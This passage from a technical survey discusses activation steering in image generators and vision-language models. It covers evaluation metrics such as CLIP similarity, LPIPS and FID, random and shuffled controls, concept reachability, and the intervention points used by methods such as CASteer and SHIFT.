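CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, has an encoder f for images and an encoder g for text. The usual measure of how well a picture x fits a text c is the cosine similarity cos(f(x), g(c)). *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), which steers diffusion models through their activations, uses this score to measure how well a picture matches the prompt, and uses the similarity between steered and unsteered pictures to measure how well content is preserved. For style, it measures how much closer steering brings a picture to the average of some reference pictures, and counts any move away from that average as zero. If negative changes are set to zero for each picture before averaging, noise can look like success. For example, changes of +0.02 and −0.02 average to zero, but setting the −0.02 to zero raises the average to +0.01.

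One can also compare the change in the picture with the change in the text. *FlowSlider* (2026) defines directional CLIP similarity as

cos(f(x′) − f(x), g(c′) − g(c))

where x and c are the original picture and prompt, and x′ and c′ the edited ones. A cosine ignores length, so a barely visible change can score as well as a large one. *FreeSliders* (2025) finds a different problem with the plain increase in CLIP similarity: it doesn't capture how far a control can move the concept or whether the picture changes smoothly along the way. In one comparison, the control with the higher score produced the worse series of pictures.

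Similarity measured over the whole picture can also rise because of side effects. If the prompt asks for a golden statue, a golden sky raises the score too. *Object-Aware Background-Controlled Editing via Weighted Velocity Guidance* (2026) found that one image editor got part of its high CLIP similarity from changes in the background. The paper therefore measures the gain in similarity separately inside and outside the target object, and uses the difference to show how well an edit stays within the object.

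### Changes outside the target

The most common measure of visual change is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs two pictures through a pretrained image network and compares the network's features at each location. As *AffectDelta* (2026) defines it,

LPIPS = Σ_ℓ (1 / (H_ℓ W_ℓ)) Σ_(i,j) ‖ω_ℓ ⊙ (φ_ℓ(x)_ij − φ_ℓ(x′)_ij)‖²

where φ_ℓ(x)_ij is the normalised feature vector at position (i, j) in layer ℓ, H_ℓ and W_ℓ are the height and width of that layer's grid, ω_ℓ holds a learned weight for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies number by number. Identical pictures score 0. Applied only to the background, LPIPS becomes a measure of selectivity.

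*One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), another paper on image editing, combines the LPIPS of the background with CLIP similarity. It multiplies each picture's similarity c by exp(−1.8d), where d is the LPIPS. A picture with c = 0.33 and d = 0.2 gets 0.33 × 0.70 = 0.23, so it scores lower than one with c = 0.30 and an untouched background. Choosing a factor other than 1.8 could change the ranking. The method also needs a background to compare, but only 556 of the 700 cases in one benchmark had a valid one, and a change of style usually affects the whole picture. LPIPS doesn't distinguish side effects from necessary consequences of an edit, such as the light that a new lamp casts on a wall. A vector that does nothing gets a perfect LPIPS of 0, so LPIPS means little without a measure of whether the edit succeeded.

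FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of pictures instead of two pictures. According to *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), it passes both sets through the Inception image classifier, takes 2,048 activations for each picture and fits a normal distribution to each set. With means m_a and m_b and covariance matrices Σ_a and Σ_b, the distance is

FID = ‖m_a − m_b‖² + Tr(Σ_a + Σ_b − 2(Σ_aΣ_b)^½)

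where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single coordinate, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Papers on steering use FID for different purposes. *SHIFT* (2026) uses it on pictures from 5,000 ordinary prompts to measure how much image quality drops as steering against nudity gets stronger. *MidSteer* (2026) computes it between steered and unsteered pictures of concepts that steering should leave alone, so it measures any change, good or bad. In both cases, FID ignores which picture belongs to which prompt. If steering turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the steered and unsteered sets could have the same distribution and an FID of 0.

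The FID estimate is also biased and depends heavily on the number of pictures. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no unbiased estimator exists. Using the same number of pictures for each model doesn't fully solve this, because the bias also depends on the generator, according to 2020 work cited in *TRIG* (2026). *M3-Score* (2026) adds that the activations don't follow the normal distribution that FID assumes, and that FID can contradict human raters and improve when the pictures are distorted.

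### From a curve to one number

A success rate at a single strength says little about the vector at other strengths. Zeng and colleagues therefore summarise the whole curve by the area under it, divided by the width of the strength range. Suppose the concept rates at five equally spaced strengths are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Straight lines between the points give four strips of equal width, and the average height is

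(0/2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9/2) / 4 = 2.55 / 4 ≈ 0.64

A perfect score of 1 would require success at every strength. Zeng and colleagues measure how well a vector from text steers images by dividing its area by that of a reference vector computed from images. They call this ratio recovery. If the text vector has an area of 0.64 and the reference has an area of 0.75, recovery is 0.64 / 0.75 = 0.85.

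If the reference has an area of only 0.44, the same vector gets a recovery of 1.45, so it appears to beat the "native" vector by almost half even though it steers no better than before. At middle layers, the reference vectors for images had an average area of 0.83 in one of the models Zeng and colleagues tested, but 0.44 and 0.43 in the other two, which were also the two with average recoveries above 1. Zeng and colleagues omit the ratio when the reference area is below 0.2, which removes only the worst cases. Tan and colleagues measure how well a vector works with new prompts by dividing one slope by another, and a weak reference distorts that ratio in the same way.

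The area also depends on where the range ends. Without the last strength, the example gives (0/2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9/2) / 3 = 0.55. Zeng and colleagues end each range just past the point where outputs break down, so recovery compares two vectors, each over its own range, rather than at equal strengths.

### Choosing the strength

Many papers report results only at the best steering strength instead of at every strength tested. If researchers choose the best strength separately for each test case, even a useless vector can seem to work. Suppose the vector has no effect, but each output has a 20% chance of showing the concept anyway. With five strengths and independent outputs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. In practice, a user has to set the strength before seeing the output, so the success rate would be 20%.

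Choosing one strength for the whole test set distorts the result less, but some of the advantage is still luck, especially if the search also covers layers and token positions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses the same 100 questions to optimise the settings and to evaluate them. A separate validation set avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test.

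### Random and shuffled controls

Any large enough push on the activations changes the output, and some changes will favour the concept by chance. The usual control is therefore a random vector of the same length, applied at the same strength. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for example, a random direction in a text model lowered the rate of an outcome labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32. At strength 16, the rate was 23.7 points higher with the intended direction than with the random one. But this experiment used only one random direction, and another might have behaved differently. Zeng and colleagues used eight in their test with the camera vector. On average, these moved the choice between "above" and "below" by −0.17, with a spread of 0.59, compared with 4.50 for the real vector.

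A control needs the same tuning as the method it is compared with. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched over layers, strengths and positions for random vectors as well as real ones. On a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, the real vectors beat the random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points, because the search had partly adapted the random vectors to the task. On mathematical problems in several languages, the real vectors scored 65.9 and the random ones 62.4. Without the search for random vectors, part of the gain from tuning would have looked like an effect of the concept.

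A control can also randomise where the steering is applied. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) steers selected attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, to improve vision-language models' answers about left, right, above and below. As a control, it applies the same rule at the same strength to randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the model. In Gemma3-4B, steering the random heads changed scores by only a few tenths of a point, so any benefit from the rule depends on which heads are steered.

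Random vectors are a fairly easy control to beat. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions points mostly in directions where they hardly vary. The model may be insensitive to these directions. A shuffled-label vector is a harder test. To make one, researchers swap the members of each original contrastive pair with probability one half and recompute the difference in means. The resulting vector tends to lie in the directions where the activations vary, but has no systematic connection with the concept. Because the swaps give the pair differences random signs, the differences mostly cancel, and with 100 pairs the vector is only about a tenth as long as a typical pair's difference. The control is therefore too weak unless researchers rescale it to the length of the real vector.

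If the real vector steers better than vectors computed from shuffled labels, the labels carry information that affects the output, but that information may not be the concept. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any other difference between the two sets. If the happy pictures contain more beaches, for example, a vector that represents only beaches would also do better than the shuffled versions. Detecting this requires measures of selectivity.

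### Whether users can get what they want

Steerability also has a broader meaning: whether a person with a goal can get a model to produce the desired output, by whatever means. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this from the question of what the model can produce at all. Let r* be the value to the user of the best possible output, r*_S the value of the best output the model can produce, and r_h the value of what the user actually obtains. Then

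r* − r_h = (r* − r*_S) + (r*_S − r_h)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If the three values are 10, 9 and 5, the model can produce almost everything the user wants, but the user loses 4 points by failing to get it. Measures such as FID concern only what the model can produce. A model that always produced the same picture would have no steerability gap but would be useless.

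To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues generated a picture with a model and asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model, so the model could certainly produce the goal. Using ten image generators, 277 people worked on 554 goal pictures, with five attempts each, and other people rated the results. The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bad descriptions don't fully explain this, because for 54% of first prompts, raters judged that the text described the goal better than it described the picture the model had made from it.

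The users' improvement was partly luck. On average, each user's best attempt scored 23% higher than their first on an automatic measure of similarity to the goal. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the first prompts without seeing the goal or the results. When they took the best of as many rewrites as the users had made, they got 52% of the users' improvement, and the best of 20 gave 87%. Choosing the best steering strength for each test case raises scores in the same way.

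The same paper also tested an alternative to rewriting prompts. The system made small random changes to the noise and the prompt's embedding, showed the user two variations of the current picture, and let the user choose one or keep the current picture. Reinforcement learning with simulated users determined how large the changes should be. In a study with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the last picture was closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for rewriting prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its users could keep a good picture, while people rewriting prompts were judged on their fifth picture even if an earlier one was closer to the goal.

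### Concepts that are hard to reach by prompting

In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) tested under controlled conditions whether steering through activations can succeed where prompts fail. They define the reachability of a combination of concepts as the share of pictures generated with a given method that contain the combination. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of two coloured shapes, one partly hidden behind the other, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The dataset had 1,000 pictures of each of 54 combinations, and the researchers could remove pictures or parts of captions.

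Each target had its own vector, optimised so that the frozen model would predict the noise correctly on pictures of that target. The vector was added either to the prompt's embedding or at the bottleneck, the narrowest point of the U-Net. With balanced training data, prompting and steering the embedding each succeeded more than 90% of the time. Steering at the bottleneck became less reliable the more concepts it had to change.

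They then made the training data worse in three ways:

- **Rare concepts.** As a concept became rarer, reachability fell slowly until about 1% of the training pictures contained it, and then dropped sharply. The drop was smaller for steering than for prompting. When no picture had a square in front, though squares still appeared at the back, prompting failed, but steering the embedding succeeded more than half the time.
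- **Incomplete captions.** When the captions left out a property such as the colour of the shape at the back, steering did better than prompting, but not by much. With fewer than two of the four properties in the captions, average reachability was below 30%. The models rendered the named properties correctly and the others almost at random.
- **Concepts that always occur together.** If the shape at the back was blue exactly when it was a circle, prompts could not separate the two properties. Steering could, with moderate success. Adding pictures of blue shapes that weren't circles also made circles of other colours easier to reach.

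A test on photographs of faces, with sex and hats as the concepts, showed the same threshold and the same problem with incomplete captions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering improved images of laboratory beakers but often failed to make a person walk left, and sometimes turned the person to the right. This may be because captions rarely mention which way someone is walking.

These results show that a failed prompt doesn't prove a model is incapable of something. It is less clear how much better steering works than prompting, because the comparison favored steering. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each vector to pictures of the target (200 for Stable Diffusion), and the embedding vector had 5,120 adjustable numbers in the shape experiments. Some of what steering produced may therefore have come from those pictures rather than from knowledge already in the model. They also chose the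 starting prompts that worked best for steering at the bottleneck, and for faces they plotted the better of the two steering methods.

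## Which visual concepts can be steered in a vision-language model

Emotions are fairly easy to steer in vision-language models, objects are somewhat harder, and visual styles and abstract concepts such as justice are harder still. Deng and colleagues compared these four kinds of concept in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They added each concept's steering vector at strength 1, one layer at a time, on about 5,000 test samples, and GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the answer. In one example, when they added the "fish" vector to a model describing a table of fruit, the model reported a glass "containing what appears to be a fish".

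| Kind of concept | Average success at the best layer | Range across models | Spread over layers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.75 | 0.56–0.90 | 0.34 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.40–0.65 | 0.07 |
| Visual style | 0.26 | 0.12–0.56 | 0.34 |
| Abstract concept | 0.25 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.43 |

Steering worked better for emotions than for abstract concepts in every model. The order of the bottom two categories, abstract concepts and styles, is less certain. Abstract concepts did better in four of the six models, and the averages are level only because of the two Qwen3-VL models. Each emotion vector mainly raised words for its own emotion, and the vectors for anger, disgust and fear hardly raised each other's words.

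Part of the gap between emotions and objects may come from the prompts. For emotions, the researchers asked the model to describe the emotional atmosphere of the image, which leaves an obvious place for an emotion in the answer. For objects, they asked for a concise description, so the model had to fit the fish into a scene without one. They also instructed GPT-4o to count steering as successful if the concept appeared in both the unsteered and steered answers, so a vector with no effect could score above zero.

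### Where in the network each kind responds

The last column of the table shows how evenly the success rate is spread over the layers. Deng and colleagues define this index as 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. In its usual form,

G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n² s̄)

where s_i is the success rate at layer i, n the number of layers and s̄ the mean rate. The index is 1 if every layer works equally well and close to 0 if only one layer works. Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in a few specific layers and spread abstract concepts across the network.

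A few false successes at every layer, though, make a weak effect look widely spread on this index. Suppose only one of 30 layers works, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of answers as successes at the others. The index is then 0.74 if the working layer has a 60% success rate, but 0.94 if its rate is only 15%. The results for style fit this pattern. The model with the highest success rate (0.56) has the lowest index (0.16), and the two models with the lowest success rates have the highest indices. False successes can't explain all the results, because emotions have both a high success rate and a fairly high index. But when Deng and colleagues instead measured how similar the answer was in meaning to the concept, the index was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four kinds of concept, and abstract concepts were less spread out than styles or emotions.

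The best layer to steer also varies with the type of concept. In the two Gemma 3 models, steering worked best in the middle layers for emotions and near the end for abstract concepts. For objects, it had one peak in the middle and another at the end, while the best layers for styles were scattered over the whole network. Other model families had different patterns.

*Line of Sight* found that steering LLaVA-Next between classes of object worked best in early to middle layers and weakened after that. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' result because the two methods use different tokens. *Line of Sight* adds its vectors to the image tokens. By the middle of the network, the model has moved the information it needs from these to the text tokens, so setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions. Deng and colleagues took their vectors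 from the last token, which influences the next word right up to the final layer. The best layer therefore depends on the token as well as the concept.

Larger models were usually easier to steer than smaller models of the same family, in six of eight comparisons. Abstract concepts had a higher spread index in both larger models, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the extra layers. They also report that the other kinds of concept become more concentrated as models grow. This was true for Qwen3-VL, but in Gemma 3 the index for objects rose from 0.01 to 0.10.

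### Why a huge rise in a logit may change nothing

Deng and colleagues also measured how much steering raised the logit of the target word. They report

boost = exp(z_steered) / exp(z_base)

where z is the word's logit. For objects in Gemma3-4B, the boost was 5.2 × 10²¹, which means that the logit rose by about 50. Yet steering succeeded only 60% of the time. With emotions, a boost of about 10⁶ was enough for 90% success, and with abstract concepts the logit actually fell while steering succeeded 30% of the time.

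The explanation lies in how a model turns logits into probabilities. The probability of word k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the boost leaves out the denominator. If steering raises every logit by 50, all the probabilities stay the same. If only the target word rises by 50, but it started 60 below the most likely word, it is still 10 below and has almost no chance. The word also needs a suitable place in the sentence, whereas a success can come from related words.

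When Deng and colleagues added object vectors while the model processed a plain white image, the boost was largest, but the model rarely mentioned the object. Steering succeeded more often on images of random noise, even though the boost was smaller, and it worked best on natural scenes. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model checks the concept against the image and suppresses it if there is no visual evidence. A simpler explanation is that a white image makes words like "blank" so likely that the object's name can't overtake them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

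Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 improved the success rate, but at strength 5 the rate collapsed in the last layers, even though the boost exceeded 10²⁵.

### Subtracting a concept

Deng and colleagues then subtracted an object's vector while the model processed a picture of that object. Doing this in the deeper layers made mentions of the object much less frequent in the model's output. But the logit of the object's name rose, with boosts of 10⁶ to 10⁸. They interpret this as compensation, because the image still shows the object and attention to the image restores what steering removed.

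This is possible, since later layers can still read the image tokens, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from the effects of steering. The boost is weak evidence for that mechanism, because the logits of competing words may have risen even more. Measuring the word's probability and attention to the relevant part of the image would test it better.

They also conclude that the model needs the direction to name the object. Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't quite test this, because it can push an activation beyond the normal range for pictures without the object, and the model might fail for that reason.

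### Lines in geometry problems

Deng and colleagues also tried to steer reasoning. Drawing an extra line, called an auxiliary line, makes some geometry problems easier. The researchers computed a vector from diagrams with and without such lines and added it while models solved problems. The vector raised the logits of words for relationships, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect". None of the three models improved significantly. The largest gain in accuracy was 1.6%, and the models explicitly constructed a line in at most 15.3% of answers.

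Deng and colleagues conclude that the models recognise auxiliary lines but don't use them as a tool for solving problems. But the fault may lie in the vector. It comes from diagrams that already contain the lines, so it should make the model describe lines rather than draw them. It is also an average over many problems, so it can't indicate which line a particular problem needs.

### Following the image or prior knowledge

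A vector can also control how a model uses an image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, collected 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert or a watermelon with a red rind. They asked each question twice, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. Pair accuracy is the share of questions for which the model prefers the right answer under both instructions.

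The six models Li and colleagues tested, from three families, averaged only 14.7% pair accuracy. Poor vision was probably not the main reason. In a separate test, they trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the image tokens in a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it could not have learned to draw extra legs. When the models were shown animals with the wrong number of legs, the reconstructions still had the wrong number in 93–98% of cases, although the models almost never answered questions about these pictures correctly.

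The separate scores show what went wrong. The models were right 45.7% of the time when told to follow the image and 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. If a is the first rate, b the second and p the pair accuracy, the share of questions with both answers wrong is

1 + p − a − b = 1 + 0.147 − 0.457 − 0.689 = 0.001

So in about 85% of cases exactly one answer was right, which means that the model preferred the same answer whatever the instruction.

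To find a direction that controls this choice, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to obey the two instructions, using 1,136 questions about places, times and surroundings. They located the layers that decide between image and prior knowledge by copying attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. At these layers they learned a vector u of length 1, such that replacing an activation's component along u with the component from the other run would also switch the answer. Finally, they returned to the original models, removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a constant c:

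h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

One value of c stands for "follow the image" and another for "use prior knowledge". Unlike ordinary steering, setting u·h to c adds a different amount to each activation. If c = 5, an activation with u·h = 2 moves forward by 3 along u, and one with u·h = 6 moves back by 1.

Pair accuracy rose from 14.7% with instructions to 37.7% with the learned vector, compared with 52.7% for the fine-tuned models. All six models improved, by 14 to 35 percentage points. A random vector at the same layers and with the same settings scored 5.9%, far below the learned vector. Both vectors were tested without instructions. In that setup, a vector that did nothing would score 0, because the model would see the same prompt twice and give the same answer. The random vector's score therefore can't be compared with the original 14.7%, though Li and colleagues make that comparison and take the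 lower score as a sign that a random vector disrupts the model.

Control is still far from complete. By the same calculation, the steered models preferred the same answer at both settings for about 57% of questions. When the generated text had to contain the exact answer, pair accuracy rose only from 8.2% to 17.9%.

Fine-tuning raised pair accuracy to almost 80% on questions about colour and about places and surroundings, which can be answered directly from the picture. It helped much less with counting and with judging which of two objects on a balance is heavier. Li and colleagues report the same ranking of question types for steering. For counting, the reconstructions suggest that the image tokens contained the information, so making the model rely on the image isn't enough if it can't turn that information into an answer.

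### Probe directions in driving scenes

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions that linear probes find in a model's activations for traffic scenes also affect its output. They generated pictures with a driving simulator, which let them change one thing and keep everything else identical. They trained probes on six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors while the models described 50 pictures per concept.

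Steering removed a pedestrian or a traffic barrel from the description in 94–100% of valid cases. For five of the models, it changed one pedestrian to two in 74–98% of cases and one barrel to two in 43–71%. It could also switch which side of a truck had a flashing indicator, or which side of the road a pedestrian was walking on. It failed to change which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, and the probes had not found a good activation direction for that either.

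These rates were scored leniently, because Theodoridis and colleagues tried five strengths on each picture and counted a success if any of them worked. They also excluded every picture whose unsteered description didn't mention the concept, and they report no comparison with random vectors. But they required the rest of the description to stay accurate, so breaking the model didn't count as a success. The pedestrian probes were also 82–98% accurate on real photographs, so they had learned more than the look of the simulator.

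The sixth model, DriveFusionQA, shows that a detectable concept can still be hard to steer. A probe on its last layer identified the number of pedestrians 82% of the time, but steering changed the number in only 3 of 38 descriptions. The model often gave a stock sentence instead, such as "The car is driving forward slowly". Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for driving weakened the link between the count and the output, but they didn't search thoroughly for the best layer and steering strength.

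### Does the model itself use the direction?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful steering shows a vector is sufficient to control a behaviour, because the output changes with α. It doesn't show that the vector is necessary, that it is the only one that works, or that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. A vector that changes the answer may therefore not be the direction the model normally uses to represent the concept.

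The driving study contains a good example. Asked which of a truck's indicators was on, InternVL3.5 was right 50% of the time, which is chance, even at the shortest distance. A probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time. Steering with a probe direction switched the side in 26 of 31 descriptions. So the information was there and the direction could change the output, but the model didn't use the information to answer the question correctly. (The prompts for the question and the description were different, which may account for part of the discrepancy.)

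In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a learned direction can make a model appear to have a connection that it lacks. In their thought experiment, a text model chooses between "is" and "are". The first coordinate of its activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and determines the verb. The activation for "man" is therefore (−3, −1) and the one for "woman" is (3, −1). Replacing the first activation's component along u = (1, 1)/√2 with the second's gives (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, although it never uses the gender coordinate.

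Sutter and colleagues used a method called Distributed Alignment Search to find such features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Li and colleagues learned their vector with the same method, so the objection applies to them too. In their favour, the vector worked on four types of question not used in its training, and the right answers were different words each time, so it can't simply promote one word. But they learned it on fine-tuned models, and they claim only that the original models can be controlled along this direction, not that those models were already using it.

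Deng and colleagues tried to test directly whether a model uses the steering vector when it sees the concept. They measured how much a word's logit changes when they add the vector v to the activations for pictures without the concept, then divided this by the change when they show matching pictures with the concept. A ratio of 1 would mean that steering changes the logit as much as seeing the concept does, and they report ratios from 0.78 to 0.98. At the last layer, however, the ratio is close to 1 for any concept. Apart from a final normalisation, the logit there is w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector. Since v is the average difference between the activations for the two sets of pictures, adding v and switching pictures both change the logit by w·v on average. The ratio is therefore informative only for vectors added at earlier layers.

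Failed steering is just as ambiguous. The low success rate for abstract concepts may mean that the models represent justice or danger poorly, or only that using one vector at one layer is a poor way to change them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that text models can represent a concept in a nonlinear form that difference in means can't steer.

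## Where to intervene in an image generator

Researchers can apply a steering vector at many points between the prompt and the picture, but they have mainly used four: the text embedding, the bottleneck of a U-Net, the outputs of the cross-attention layers, and the blocks of a diffusion transformer. To make a face look older, for example, one would compute the vector from different activations at each point, and it would affect the picture by a different route. The studies below don't measure this edit at all four points, so the comparison relies partly on other edits, such as removing the cartoon dog Snoopy.

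### The text embedding

The earliest place to intervene is the output of the text encoder. To age a face, one can subtract the embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of an old man" and add the result to the embedding of a new prompt. The denoising network then runs as usual. *FreeSliders* describes another method, Prompt Sliders, which learns a new embedding for the concept and adjusts how much it contributes.

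The result depends on which embedding one steers. Steering the embedding worked well in the small models of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues. But FLUX.1 receives the prompt as both a sequence of T5 vectors, one per token, and a single pooled CLIP vector that adjusts the computation in every block. When *SHIFT* steered only the pooled vector to remove Snoopy, the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the name fell only from 28.0 to 26.5 (on a scale where 100 is a perfect match). The T5 vectors still described Snoopy. Steering the pooled vector also can't target one person if the prompt describes several.

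### The bottleneck of the U-Net

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) was the first paper to steer a diffusion model through its activations. It used frozen models that generate faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms without a prompt, so there was no text embedding to change.

They first tried to shift the noise ε that the network predicts, and found that this hardly changed the picture. The reason lies in how the sampler uses ε. Leaving out random noise, each step computes

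x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · P + D

where P = (x_t − √(1−a_t) ε) / √a_t is the predicted clean picture, D = √(1−a_(t−1)) ε points back towards the noisy one, and a_t rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise disappears. A shift in ε enters P with a minus sign and D with a plus sign. If a_t = 0.50 and a_(t−1) = 0.51, a shift of 1 changes x_(t−1) by −0.714 through P and by +0.700 through D, which leaves only −0.014.

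Kwon and colleagues therefore used the shifted prediction in P and the original one in D, which makes the change in this example about 50 times as large. Altering the sampler this way isn't always necessary. Small changes can add up over many steps, as they do in normal generation, and later methods steer successfully with the sampler unchanged.

They then moved the shift from the predicted noise to the bottleneck, which they called h-space. They trained the shift for a smile, Δh, to move the predicted picture in CLIP's embedding space in the same direction as the change in text from "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty to keep the rest of the picture close to the original. They report that the same Δh has the same effect on different pictures, that scaling it changes the strength of the attribute, that shifts for several attributes can be added together, and that Δh is similar at all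 denoising steps.

Their examples include making faces younger. They trained the smile shift only in the positive direction, but a negative multiple of it also worked, so a negative multiple of the "young" shift should make a face older.

Eighty people compared the bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces, but in only 63% for changes that take the face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character. However, almost all the experiments computed Δh from the current activations with a small network, so they don't show that one fixed vector is enough. In the experiment with a fixed shift, Kwon and colleagues optimised the shift to make one face smile, then added it to other faces, which also smiled. The same kind of shift applied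 to the predicted noise distorted the other faces.

Researchers still use the bottleneck. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Kwon and colleagues' sampling scheme. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that in a latent diffusion model, the bottleneck activations for different artists form separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. But a U-Net also has skip connections that carry finer feature maps around the bottleneck, so shifting the bottleneck activations affects only part of the information that determines the picture. Most diffusion transformers have no bottleneck.

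### Cross-attention outputs

In a U-Net, and in diffusion transformers with cross-attention, the prompt affects the image only through the cross-attention layers. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore steers the outputs of all these layers. It computes its steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differ only by an added phrase, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). Both images in a pair start from the same noise. The steering vector s is the difference between the layer's mean outputs with and without the phrase, taken over all patches and pairs and rescaled to length 1. Each layer and denoising step has its own vector. *CASteer* uses 50 pairs for objects and 210 for concepts that involve people.

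To erase a concept, they change each patch's output c to

c′ = c − β(s·c)s

so the change depends on how strongly the patch already expresses the concept. Suppose s = (1, 0) and c = (3, 4). With β = 1, the result is (0, 4), which has no component along s. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which gives (−3, 4). This has the same length as the original and points away from the concept. But a patch with c = (−3, 4) would become (3, 4), so the formula would add the concept where it was absent. A second version of the method, with clipping, changes only patches where s·c is positive.

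The product s·c also indicates where the concept appears in the image. In Stable Diffusion XL, it was high only for the patches that became Snoopy, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. This makes erasing a concept easier than adding one. Old age can be removed from a face by measuring it in each patch and subtracting that amount. A young face has little old age to measure, so making it look older requires choosing the strength and the patches some other way. Gaintseva and colleagues give only example pictures as evidence for adding and switching concepts.

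On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Steering to erase this content reduced the count to 12, or 7 with clipping, compared with 18 for the best earlier method. On ordinary prompts, FID improved slightly, from 14.0 to 13.0. A single vector averaged over seven kinds of harmful content was much less effective, lowering the share of inappropriate pictures from 48.9% to 25.6%. In a test of erasing Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised the style in 95% of pictures before steering and 25% after. Its accuracy for other artists fell from 95% to 86%.

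The results for Snoopy are less clear-cut. People saw the dog in only 3.3% of steered pictures, but steering also changed unrelated pictures. The FID between steered and unsteered pictures was 90 for Mickey Mouse and 37 for legislators. DoCo, which fine-tunes the weights, lowered the similarity to "Snoopy" almost as much and changed the other pictures less, with FIDs of 31 and 6. Steering did better when the prompt described a concept without naming it. Asked for "a mouse from Disneyland", a model trained with DoCo to forget Mickey still drew him, while the steered model didn't. DoCo also failed on nudity, as the detector found more exposed body parts in its pictures than in the original model's.

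### The blocks of a diffusion transformer

FLUX.1 has no cross-attention layers. *SHIFT* adds its vectors to the text tokens after each of the model's 19 dual-stream blocks, and also steers the pooled CLIP embedding. It does not steer the later, single-stream blocks.

The paper uses a short calculation to justify correcting a block's output rather than only what the block adds. Suppose a text activation enters a block with the value 2 for "a face" and 5 for "an old face", and the block adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The output for the old face is 7. Correcting only what the block adds gives 2 + 2 = 4, because the difference at the input remains, while correcting the block's output gives exactly 7. This calculation covers one pair and one block, but SHIFT averages over many pairs, rescales the vectors and adds them after all 19 blocks, so it doesn't reproduce the target activation.

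The experiments support steering the block outputs. Steering the attention outputs and steering the block outputs lowered the similarity to "Snoopy" about equally, to 18.6 and 18.7, but steering the block outputs changed unrelated pictures less. The FID for pictures of Pikachu, for example, was 40 with block outputs and 74 with attention outputs.

Unlike most methods, SHIFT computes a separate vector for each text position. In a test that steered the attention outputs with equal strength in each case, these position-specific vectors lowered the similarity to "Snoopy" from 28.3 to 15.9. One vector averaged over all positions lowered it to 22.8, and the weights of a linear classifier lowered it to 23.9.

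The strength is the product of three numbers:

α = γ · c · η

The constant γ is the base strength. The number c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept, limited to between 0 and 0.15. The last factor, η, is approximately p / (1 − p), capped at 20, where p is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the current activations contain the concept. With γ = 225, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the strength is 22.5. If p drops to 0.2, the strength falls to 5.6. After adding or subtracting αv, SHIFT rescales each activation to its previous length, so steering changes only the activation's direction.

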